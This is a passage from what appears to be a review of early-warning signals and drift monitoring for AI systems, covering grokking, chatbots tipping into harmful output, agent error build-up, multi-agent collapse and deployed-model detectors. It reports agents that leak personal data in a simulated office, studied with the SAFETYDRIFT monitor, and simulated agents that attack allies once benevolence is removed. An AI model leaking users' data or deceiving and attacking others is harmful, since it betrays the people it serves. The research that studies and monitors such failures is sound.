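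Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, did include such tasks. His signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. One copy of the network trains on batch $A$ and then $B$, and another trains on $B$ and then $A$. If their weights end up at $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, the defect is

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

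where $\eta g_A$ and $\eta g_B$ are the steps that the two batches would produce from the starting point. The order makes no difference where the loss has a constant slope, and it matters more where the loss curves strongly.

The alarm threshold included a tenfold rise in the defect. In all 12 runs that grokked, the defect crossed the threshold 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. On two harder tasks that the network never grokked, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold. It eventually rose more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early in training. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. A 100-fold threshold would separate these runs, but it would shorten the lead time, and an analyst could choose it only after seeing the results.

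Another of Xu's measurements looks more specific to grokking. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from ten successive weight updates. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank before grokking in all 12 runs, but it shrank in only one of 12 comparison runs. However, the comparison runs had no weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, so the difference may reflect weight decay rather than the approach of grokking.

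*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests the commutator defect on two language-like tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked, and in at least 14 of the 15 bracket runs. Another proposed precursor, a change in how concentrated the movement of the weights is, came before grokking on brackets but after it on commands.

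Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. In the longest case, the alarm went off at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000. Xu describes this as a warning window of 97%, but an alarm that early gives little idea of when the change will happen.

### A split that prevents grokking

Addition gives the same answer in either order. If a researcher splits the pairs at random, about half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so a network tested on 12 + 45 may have trained on 45 + 12. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap by keeping mirrored pairs on the same side of the split. They kept the model, the training method and the size of the training set the same. The network did not grok with any of ten random seeds, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low.

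Two proposed precursors of grokking appeared even though grokking did not occur. The first, a series of sudden spikes in the training loss, looked much like the spikes in a run that grokked, so an alarm based on it would have been false. The second was Fourier structure, in which a network represents numbers as waves and a few frequencies come to dominate. It was much weaker than in a network that had grokked, so a strict threshold might have avoided a false alarm, but the structure still wrongly suggested progress.

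Tian and colleagues did not test spectral heat capacity, so their result is not evidence against it. Their split would be a demanding test of it, though, because the runs with and without grokking are closely matched. The split also allows tests near the boundary between grokking and no grokking, because grokking gradually returned as Tian and colleagues reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

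### Signals from attention heads

An attention head is a part of a language model that determines which earlier words to draw on at each point. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tracked how similar the heads' attention patterns were and how much the spread of attention varied between heads. Computing both measures every ten steps added about 3% to the training time of a small network.

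Verma's runs also have a clear control parameter, weight decay. The networks mostly failed to grok when it was below about 0.016, and all their heads became identical when it was 10. Grokking took 83 passes through the training data at a weight decay of 2 and 1,090 at 0.1. This slowing near a threshold is in the change itself, not in the recovery from a disturbance. The delay also grew faster near the threshold than the inverse-square-root scaling that a simple fold bifurcation would produce.

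Of 20 networks that Verma trained for 20,000 passes, four later lost accuracy on held-out pairs. Such a loss is closer to what operators fear than grokking, which is an improvement.

Verma tested whether measurements after 1,000 passes could predict which networks would grok and keep their accuracy. A classifier trained on 998 runs had an AUC of 0.80 on 50 new runs with different weight-decay settings. This was below the 0.85 that Verma had required in advance, so he describes the measurements as correlational only. The classifier used weight decay, the size of the weights and the current accuracy as well as measurements of the attention heads, so its score does not reflect the attention heads alone. Weight decay was the most influential input.

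### Models that learn after release

The spam filter's operator could compute spectral heat capacity from the filter's loss on each of a fixed set of labelled messages, recorded after every update. The indicator would need to outperform a baseline, the average loss on those messages. With one update a night, a window of 100 updates would cover more than three months, so a change that develops within a few weeks would barely affect the indicator.

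Changing data can cause false alarms, a problem the grokking experiments avoid by using a fixed training set. If a new type of scam arrived, several nights of updates would lower the losses on all similar messages together. Spectral heat capacity would then rise even though the filter was adapting as intended.

Alarm thresholds would not carry over either. Verma found that even on the same addition task, a network without attention heads needed several times more weight decay to grok than a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Most of the networks that grokked had about a million weights or fewer, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion.

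A developer who notices a bad change during training can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a late alarm does little harm. After release, users may already have received bad answers by the time the alarm comes. The operator could reduce this risk by testing each update before it goes live. Quick detection would then often be enough, without a forecast.

She could also save each night's messages and replay the updates in different random orders. This would show how often the indicator rises when the filter's behaviour does not change, which few lake studies could measure. The replays would not capture how spammers respond to the filter, because the saved messages stay the same whatever the filter does.

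## Experiments on conversations, agents and populations of agents

A conversation, a working agent or a group of agents carries state in its text even when the model's weights are frozen. In 2026, several research groups studied how such systems fail. Many of the failures look like steady drift or accumulating errors, which variance and autocorrelation would not detect. The closest counterpart to the model lake is a simulated community of 25 agents, which collapsed in some versions.

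### Conversations that drift across a boundary

A chatbot can produce several acceptable sentences and then turn to false or harmful ones. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, trace this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier part of the text gets. They represent the conversation so far by a vector $C$, typical acceptable output by $B$ and typical unacceptable output by $D$. The next output tends to be of the type whose vector has the larger dot product with $C$. The sign of one number therefore decides which type comes next:

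$$x = C \cdot (D - B)$$

Output is acceptable while $x$ is negative and unacceptable once it is positive. Each new sentence becomes part of the conversation, so it moves $C$ and changes $x$.

A made-up example shows how the output can tip after a run of good sentences. Suppose the user's question alone gives $x = -0.45$, each acceptable sentence alone would give $x = 0.1$, and all parts of the text have equal weight. After $n$ acceptable sentences,

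$$x_n = \frac{-0.45 + 0.1\,n}{1+n}$$

This rises from −0.45 to −0.18, −0.08, −0.04, −0.01 and finally 0.01, so the sixth sentence is unacceptable. An acceptable sentence can pull towards unacceptable output because a dot product depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. If $B$ and $D$ point in similar directions and $D$ is longer, $B \cdot D$ can exceed $B \cdot B$. Johnson and Huo's full formula also allows for unequal attention.

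The example is a drift rather than a loss of stability, because nothing pulls $x$ back to a resting value while the output is still acceptable. There is therefore no recovery to slow down. If each acceptable sentence contributed −0.1 instead of 0.1, $x$ would rise from −0.45 towards −0.1 and never reach zero. In both cases the remaining distance to the final value shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+n)$, so autocorrelation would not distinguish the safe conversation from the one that tips. The value of $x$ would be more informative, and Johnson and Huo propose monitoring it as the model writes. This takes only a few dot products per word or word fragment, but it requires access to the model's internal state and example phrases for each topic.

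Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would tip at once or later in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two close to the boundary. Across all 18 cases it was right in 16, but always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13.

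The test is also not fully independent, because one of the two measures of observed tipping uses the same dot products as the prediction. As a separate check, Johnson and Huo had 704 generated sentences classified by meaning, and the classifications agreed with the internal measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both exceptions involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". The check counted off-topic and garbled sentences as unacceptable, so that label covers much more than harmful advice.

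Two later papers, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) and *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), extend the work to a seventh model, with 12 billion parameters. Each reports 19 correct predictions out of 21, but both used the same seven models and three questions, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Huo and Johnson describe tipping as a first passage, the first time a moving state crosses a boundary. They found tipping even when the model always chose the most likely next word. The output then has no randomness, so there are no chance fluctuations from which to compute a variance.

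The fusion-fission paper also examines 207,443 real chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable, but the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Undesirable replies tended to follow one another, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.09, compared with −0.07 when Johnson and Huo shuffled the replies within each conversation. This does not show that autocorrelation rises before the first undesirable reply. The data also include no conversations with people who came to no harm, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

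### Errors that agents do not recover from

An agent can fail a long task because of a single early mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task that took between 2 and 32 steps, with 10,664 runs in total. In one kind, the agent followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. The other three were bookkeeping exercises, such as updating account balances or editing a string of letters.

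If each step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, an agent completes $H$ steps without error with probability $r^H$. With $r = 0.95$, this probability is 66% for 8 steps, 44% for 16 and 19% for 32. Mittal found that a curve of this form fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded every time with 4 links, 67% of the time with 8 and 27% with 16. All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, so the shape of the decline is more useful than the specific step counts at which it occurred.

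A graph of these success rates compares tasks of different lengths, so a drop in it does not show one agent approaching a threshold. The drop can still look like a collapse, particularly in the eight combinations where success stayed high up to a certain length and then fell sharply. If $r$ is constant, an agent is no closer to a change at step 30 than at step 3.

In long runs, the first error tended to occur about a third of the way through, and the agent rarely recovered from it. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Mittal concludes that the risk of error rises as the run goes on, but accuracy would also fall at constant risk if errors went uncorrected. If 3% of the agents still on track went wrong at each step and stayed wrong, about 86% would still be right after 5 steps and 44% after 27. To show that the risk itself rises, a study would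 have to measure it only among agents that have made no mistake so far.

Critical slowing down would require an agent that corrects its small mistakes but takes longer and longer to do so as it approaches failure. Mittal's agents mostly do not correct them at all, so a check after each step is more promising than a statistic computed over many steps. The check would detect an error only after it had happened, but that could still be long before the task failed.

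Mittal also tested whether long texts cause the decline by giving some agents a shortened history and a summary of the current state. As the number of steps grew, their success fell faster than that of agents with the full history. An operator who shortens histories to save money could therefore make an agent less reliable. Mittal's projections for real workloads are harder to use. Mittal gives a success rate of 42% for 8 steps and an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is only 2%. Averaging over models with very different reliabilities could produce the higher figure, but that average would not describe any particular agent.

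### A risk level that only rises

Some violations build up over several steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent may leak personal data by reading customer records, writing a summary and emailing it. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tried to predict such violations from the agent's earlier steps.

They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 tasks in a simulated office. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules turned these three facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From 285 of the runs they estimated a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the present one:

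| Present level | Stays at this level | Moves to a higher level short of violation | Violation at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | – |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | – | 7% |

The chance of a violation within several steps is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to one. From the mild level, the chance within two steps is about 24%, which combines 13% for an immediate violation, 74% × 13% for a violation after one step at the mild level, and 13% × 7% for a violation by way of the elevated level. The chance within five steps is 46%. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task categories and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within several steps passes a threshold.

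On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A second language model that judged each action separately caught 53% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38% of the safe runs.

Task category may explain nearly all of this success. Across the 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 technical tasks. An alarm that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent's first step would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). A fairer test would check whether the monitor distinguishes safe from unsafe runs within the data-handling category, the only one with a substantial number of both.

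The definition of a violation also inflates the numbers. The rules count a violation when an agent sends an email after reading sensitive data, even if it removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless.

Dhodapkar and Pishori designed their model without recovery, so its forecast does not depend on recovery slowing down. An agent that has read a password cannot unread it, so exposure to data never falls, and no agent leaves the violated level. Every agent would therefore commit a violation if it ran forever, but this follows from the model's design and is not an experimental finding. The model is useful for estimating the chance of a violation within the length of a real task.

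### Communities of agents that collapse

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ecological experiment. It introduces CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, needs about one unit a day, and leaves the community permanently if it doesn't have enough. Agents get more resources by working in one of three factories, which together can produce at most 25 units a day. A factory becomes more efficient as more agents work there, but the gain levels off. Its workers share the output equally. Agents can also explore, send one another messages and gifts, attack one another, propose to merge factories, or raise new members.

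The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, but gave the agents no roles. Removing benevolence or security from all agents soon made the population collapse. Removing tradition made the population boom briefly and then settle. In one community without benevolence, an agent gave a gift to an ally and later sent the ally the message "Sorry, it's just business" while attacking it.

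The share of agents with a given value is a plausible control parameter. When Zhang and colleagues varied it in steps of 25 percentage points, the average population changed abruptly at about 25% when they removed benevolence and at about 75% when they strengthened power. But with only five settings, a true jump is hard to distinguish from a steep but smooth change.

To look for alternative states, they ran communities that started with between 3 and 33 agents and changed the values of half the agents. For each population size, they estimated the average change in population by the next day. This change is zero at a large, stable population size and at a smaller, unstable one, below which the community tends to die out. The difference between the two sizes is the number of agents the community can lose before it collapses, and it would shrink to zero at a fold bifurcation.

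Zhang and colleagues then measured lag-1 autocorrelation from the daily population sizes:

| Condition | Gap (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| Values unchanged | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

Across the four conditions, autocorrelation is higher where the gap is smaller, as theory predicts. If the two measures were unrelated, this order would still occur by chance one time in 24. The two measures also come from the same runs, so they are not independent.

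This comparison between conditions does not test whether autocorrelation rises before a collapse. The researchers computed one autocorrelation per condition, using only the runs that did not collapse, and the agents' values stayed fixed during those runs instead of moving slowly towards a threshold. Like the yeast experiment, the comparison therefore gives no lead time.

The autocorrelation may not measure recovery from small disturbances either. Many of the communities started far from their stable size, and a population that grows steadily from 6 agents to 25 has a similar size from one day to the next whether or not it is stable. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an average size, which does not remove this trend. The results at longer intervals also fit poorly with a single recovery rate, which would reduce an autocorrelation of 0.958 at one day to about 0.7 at eight days. In the communities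 without tradition, it had dropped below zero after eight to ten days.

A direct test would be inexpensive by the standards of field ecology. Researchers could remove benevolence from one more agent every few weeks in some communities, leave other communities unchanged, and compare the trends in variance and autocorrelation, using the population itself as a baseline.

The main results held with a second model, Mistral Medium, and the effect of benevolence also appeared in communities of 100 agents. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that CIVA is a stress test in which resources are scarce and no institutions keep order. Their thresholds should not carry over to other settings.

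### Fluctuation peaks that come from bias

Larger fluctuations in a group of agents do not necessarily mean that the agents are influencing one another more. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of a language model on a square grid, each with a state of "yes" or "no". One agent at a time received the states of its four neighbours and chose its own state. De Nobili varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's answers are, and repeated the experiment with three small open models.

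The setup resembles the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. As an Ising magnet approaches its critical temperature, atoms influence one another over longer distances and the magnet's overall alignment fluctuates very widely. De Nobili measured the corresponding fluctuations in the average answer. In all three language models, they peaked at some temperature, and the peaks were higher on larger grids. For Phi-4-mini, the peak grew with grid size at the same rate as in an Ising magnet, within the margin of error.

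De Nobili then used the record of every answer to separate two influences:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2\,(h + Jk)$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours in state "yes" minus the number in state "no", $J$ is the influence of each neighbour and $h$ is the model's own preference for "yes". In all three models, $h$ was generally much larger than $J$. Llama 3.1 had the strongest influence between neighbours, with $J \approx 0.35$ and $h \approx 2.8$ at the lowest temperature. By this formula, an agent whose four neighbours were all in state "no" would still answer "yes" 94% of the time.

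In Phi-4-mini, $J$ was about zero, so the agents hardly affected one another. But the bias $h$ fell from about 2.7 to almost zero as the temperature rose to 0.3. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the variance of a single answer is $1 - \tanh^2 h$. The variance is 0.018 at $h = 2.7$, where the model almost always answers "yes", and 0.79 at $h = 0.5$, where it answers "yes" 73% of the time. It therefore rises about 44-fold because the bias fades. An analyst who expected a tipping point could easily mistake this rise for one. As with the variance of an error rate, the analyst can correct for this by subtracting the variance that the average answer already explains.

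Pooling runs probably added to the peak De Nobili measured in a third model, Mistral 7B. To cancel the preference for "yes", he ran each experiment in two versions, with the labels swapped in one, and pooled the results. Near the peak, the average answer was about 1 in one version and −0.5 in the other. On the largest grid, of 35 by 35 agents, that difference alone would give a value of about 64 on his scale, compared with a measured peak of about 80. Pooling records from different prompts or user groups could cause a false alarm in the same way.

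An operator who logs what each agent saw and how it answered can use De Nobili's formula to estimate $J$ and $h$ separately. A rising $J$ would be a reason to worry that agents could tip one another, while a changing $h$ would suggest a cause in the model or its prompt.

### Herds that form at the start

In other settings, agents do follow one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. This version used 48 newly generated songs, 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

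For each model, the researchers ran one population of 1,440 agents that could not see one another's choices. They also ran 16 separate populations, or "worlds", of 720 agents that could see how many recommendations each song had so far. In eight of these worlds, the list also put the most popular songs first.

When agents could see the counts, different songs became hits in different worlds. With only the counts visible, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did for 12 of the 13 models. When the list was also sorted by popularity, this held for all 13. In the original experiment, the ranking of songs moved closer to their independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds as more people took part. With language models, the ranking did not reliably correct itself in this way. More capable models generally herded less.

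Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison with people is only qualitative, because people heard the songs while the models read lyrics. Each population also contained only copies of one model, and a mixed group might herd less.

This kind of failure allows little early warning. All songs start with no recommendations, and chance events among the first few agents lead each world to a different outcome. There is no long-established regime that gradually loses stability. By the time an operator has enough data for a moving window, the outcome may be largely settled.

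The counts would also mislead an analyst. If a song has 10 of the first 100 recommendations, one more raises its share from 10% to 10.9%. If it has 100 of the first 1,000, one more raises its share only to 10.1%. Successive values of a song's share therefore become more alike as the total grows, even if the agents behave exactly as before. Hashemi and colleagues used a better method, running several copies of the same population to see how far they diverge. An operator could do this before release to measure how vulnerable the system is, but not to predict when it will go wrong.

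### Predicting a cascade from single agents

Researchers can question one AI agent thousands of times under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with fish or Reddit users. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used this repeated questioning to predict cascades without waiting for signs of instability. The study simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B. A few agents began by sharing a political post. The others learned how many of their contacts had shared it and decided whether to share it too. Those that declined could decide again each time the number grew.

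To predict the outcome, the researchers first measured $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares the post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination. Since an agent gets a new chance with every additional contact who shares, the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr)$$

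If an agent's probabilities of sharing at the first, second and third contacts were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that it had shared by the third would be $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 50%.

An existing theory of cascades predicts the spread across the whole network from these probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that a given contact has shared the post. The theory gives the next value of this probability as a function $G(q)$, and the cascade stops at the lowest $q$ for which $G(q) = q$. On denser networks, this low solution disappears when the share of agents who start the cascade passes a tipping point, and the post then spreads to most of the network. In the simulations, the tipping point was between about 6% and 21%, depending on the network and the post. The predictions, including the tipping points, mostly agreed closely with the full simulations, although two of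 the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Critical slowing down also occurs in this theory. Near the resting value, each step of the calculation multiplies a small deviation by $G'$, the slope of $G$, which approaches 1 at the tipping point. The total effect of a small disturbance is proportional to $1/(1 - G')$, which is 2 when the slope is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Baumann and Starnini used this quantity to calculate how errors in the measured probabilities affect the prediction, but did not test it as a warning. It might serve as one, because an operator who saw many small cascades on a network should see their average size grow as the network neared its tipping point.

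The predictions failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had, even though the fraction is the same. With an average over agents with different numbers of contacts, the theory predicted that a post would spread throughout a network with a few highly connected agents from almost any starting point, but it spread to only 4% to 13% of agents. On a sparse network, the same averaging failed to predict a cascade in which a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of agents to 73%.

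The agreement with the full measurements is good partly because the agents were designed to have no memory and to base each decision only on the post and the two numbers, so a complete table of their answers should predict what they do. This table took roughly two million queries for each post, and agents with memories, different instructions or changing goals would need a much larger one.

The table also applies only to the prompt used to produce it. Mistral 7B followed its contacts closely when Baumann and Starnini told it to maximise engagement on social media, but mostly followed its own preference when De Nobili asked it to choose between "yes" and "no". An operator who rewords the agents' instructions would have to measure their responses again before relying on the old tipping point.

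## What monitoring of deployed systems shows

Operators usually monitor deployed models with change detectors, which compare recent errors or inputs with earlier ones and so detect a change only after it has begun. These methods don't require a theory of how a system loses stability, so they work on frozen models as well as on systems that carry state. They can also catch sudden failures that no early-warning indicator could predict.

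A review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that only 9% had a plan for monitoring after release. Clinicians who check a model's performance often do so by hand and at irregular intervals.

### A detector with two levels

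Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, review dozens of detectors that follow a model's errors. Many of them build on the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which keeps a running error rate. If a share $p_i$ of the first $i$ predictions was wrong, the standard deviation of that share is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

The method then works as follows:

1. After each prediction whose correct answer is available, update $p_i$ and $s_i$.
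2. If $p_i + s_i$ is the lowest value so far, store the two numbers as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. Give a warning if $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$.
4. Raise an alarm if it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

Suppose a spam filter gets 5% of its first 2,000 messages wrong. The standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points, which puts the warning level at 5.97% and the alarm level at 6.46%. If a new kind of scam then doubles the error rate to 10% and the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 220 more messages and the alarm after about 490.

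Unlike in ecology, a warning here means that a change has probably begun, because both levels respond to mistakes the filter has already made. The filter is already failing throughout the 270 messages between the two levels, so they don't count as lead time.

A long stable record makes DDM slower to detect a change, since the old results dilute the new ones. If the filter had handled 20,000 messages before the scam appeared, the warning would take about 640 messages and the alarm about 1,300. One variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, reduces this problem by regularly discarding old data. Another, the Early Drift Detection Method, tracks the distance between one error and the next. It detects gradual changes better than the original but, despite its name, does not forecast them.

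Cumulative-sum methods add up small excesses and raise an alarm when the total reaches a set level. For the same filter, an operator might add 1 for each error, subtract 0.075 for every message, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. At an error rate of 5%, the total tends to fall. At 10%, it grows by 0.025 per message on average and reaches an alarm level of 10 after about 400 messages. The Page-Hinkley test, another common detector, works on the same principle.

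Adaptive-window methods such as ADWIN compare the older and newer parts of a window of recent results. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the method reports a change and drops the older data. The window grows while conditions are stable, so the method can detect smaller differences. Quadrupling the data in both parts roughly halves the smallest difference it can detect.

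### Changes that do not matter

A busy system produces so much data that a detector can find changes too small to matter. With a million labelled predictions, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9% is more than four standard errors. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, therefore proposes that operators choose a tolerable deviation in advance and raise an alarm only when the model's quality differs from its baseline by more than that. An unexplained improvement of that size would also set off the alarm, which Heinrichs considers useful because someone should find out why it happened.

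The overall error rate can also rise when the model works as before. Suppose a screening model correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, it misclassifies 20% of all patients. If only a tenth are ill, it misclassifies 28%, because more of the patients are healthy and it makes more errors on healthy patients. Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated a classifier with these accuracies in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. A change in the mix of classes raised DDM's chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points.

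Prati and de Faria avoided this by tracking accuracy separately for positive and negative cases, which almost eliminated the extra false alarms. However, this leaves little data for detecting a change in a rare class. When the share of positive cases that the model recognised fell by 20 percentage points, their method detected the drop in only 19% of runs with about 25 positive cases after the change, compared with 85% of runs with about 250.

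An average can understate harm as well as overstate it. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75% for a group that makes up one patient in twenty, overall accuracy falls by one point. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance, then finding out which patients the change affects.

### Waiting for labels

Detectors that track errors need to know which answers were wrong. At 500 messages a day, the spam filter's alarm would come within a day of the scam's appearance if users reported mistakes immediately, but after about 11 days if reports took ten days. Sometimes the correct answer never becomes known. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so it discovers its model's mistakes only among the applicants it approved.

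An operator can estimate the missing labels. Prati and de Faria count each case still awaiting a label according to the model's own probabilities, so a payment that the model gives an 80% chance of being fraudulent counts as 0.8 of a fraud. This works if 80% of such payments really are fraudulent. A shift can make those probabilities wrong, and the estimate unreliable, when the operator most needs it. In tests on real data, the correction restored some estimates of how many positive cases the model caught, but only partly succeeded for other measures.

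Some monitors work without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M, which is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model perform worse. It relies on the idea that models which fit the same training data equally well tend to disagree more on inputs they handle badly.

The developer trains the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible answers as well as a best one. Before release, D3M takes a batch of familiar inputs, draws many alternative sets of answers and measures how often each set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It records the highest disagreement rate and repeats the process on many batches, which shows how high the rate goes when nothing has changed. After release, it computes the highest rate for each new batch in the same way. If the operator accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, D3M raises an alarm when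 the new rate is higher than 90% of those recorded before release.

D3M's developers tested it on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, half a year at a time. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data that included more and more patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer alarms when performance was nearly stable.

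D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 50 patients from unfamiliar hospitals, it detected a harmful shift in heart-disease data 69% of the time on average, though this rate varied widely between runs. On images of lymph-node tissue, the detection rate reached 99%. Too much randomness in the alternative answers can make D3M raise an alarm for every batch, so this setting needs to be chosen carefully.

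A monitor that uses only inputs and the model's answers cannot detect when only the correct answers have changed. If a new illness produced the same readings as sepsis, the sepsis model would receive familiar inputs and give its usual answers, and the alternative answers would differ no more than before. To detect the change, the operator would need at least a few labels, for example from doctors reviewing a random sample of cases each week.

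### What the benchmarks find

Few real datasets record exactly when a change happened, which makes detectors hard to compare. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing changes and then inserted an artificial one at a random point. They tested 14 detectors, with 50 runs for each dataset and type of change. They counted an alarm as correct if it came between the start of the change and a cutoff 500 to 2,500 predictions after the change was complete, depending on the dataset.

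The table gives the results of six detectors for two types of gradual change, one in which a class received another class's label and one in which the input columns changed places.

| Detector | Label changes caught | Correct alarms | Input changes caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 78% | 6% | 69% | 4% |
| ADWIN | 27% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| GMA (moving average of errors) | 100% | 8% | 100% | 7% |
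| SEED (compares two windows of errors) | 59% | 23% | 87% | 33% |
| STEPD (compares recent and overall accuracy) | 54% | 23% | 84% | 33% |
| ABCD(X) (inputs only) | 0% | 0% | 76% | 66% |

GMA caught every change because it raised alarms so often. For gradual changes, the period in which an alarm counted as correct covered about 11% of a stream on average, so random alarms would have been right about 11% of the time, and GMA's were right no more often. SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors across the benchmark, but even they raised two or three false alarms for each correct one here. ABCD(X) was the most precise at detecting changed inputs and, as expected, did not detect changed labels.

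The benchmark probably made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the detectors received every label immediately and shuffling removed the natural stretches of easy and hard cases. Prati and de Faria set alarm thresholds on shuffled records of electricity prices and airline delays. When they restored the original order, 68% to 99% of runs without an inserted fault set off an alarm.

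Some of these alarms may have come from real changes that nobody had labelled. Others came from autocorrelation in the errors. On the electricity records, one correction for autocorrelation reduced false alarms from 99% of runs to between 22% and 25%, but it also reduced detection of an inserted fault from above 90% to between 9% and 29%. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would face the same difficulty.

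However, the benchmark's model kept learning after each change, so its error rate could recover before a detector flagged the change. A frozen model's errors would persist, leaving more time for detection.

Studies also disagree about the best detector because they measure different things. Average delay, for instance, usually leaves out missed changes, so a detector that catches one change in ten after 50 predictions looks faster than one that catches nine in ten after 200. Cerqueira and colleagues recommend always reporting the delay with the share of changes caught.

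*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) compared eight measures of drift detection quality using 20,000 pairs of randomly generated changes and alarms. Even the most closely related measures had a correlation of only about 0.5. The paper also tested the popular shortcut of judging a detector by the accuracy of a model retrained at each alarm. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes but also more false alarms, because frequent retraining helps the model even when nothing has changed.

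Komorniczak cites earlier work by Albert Bifet in which retraining at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any detector Bifet tested. An operator who can retrain cheaply may therefore not need a detector to decide when to retrain, though retraining on a schedule requires a steady supply of new labels.

### What records of real failures would have allowed

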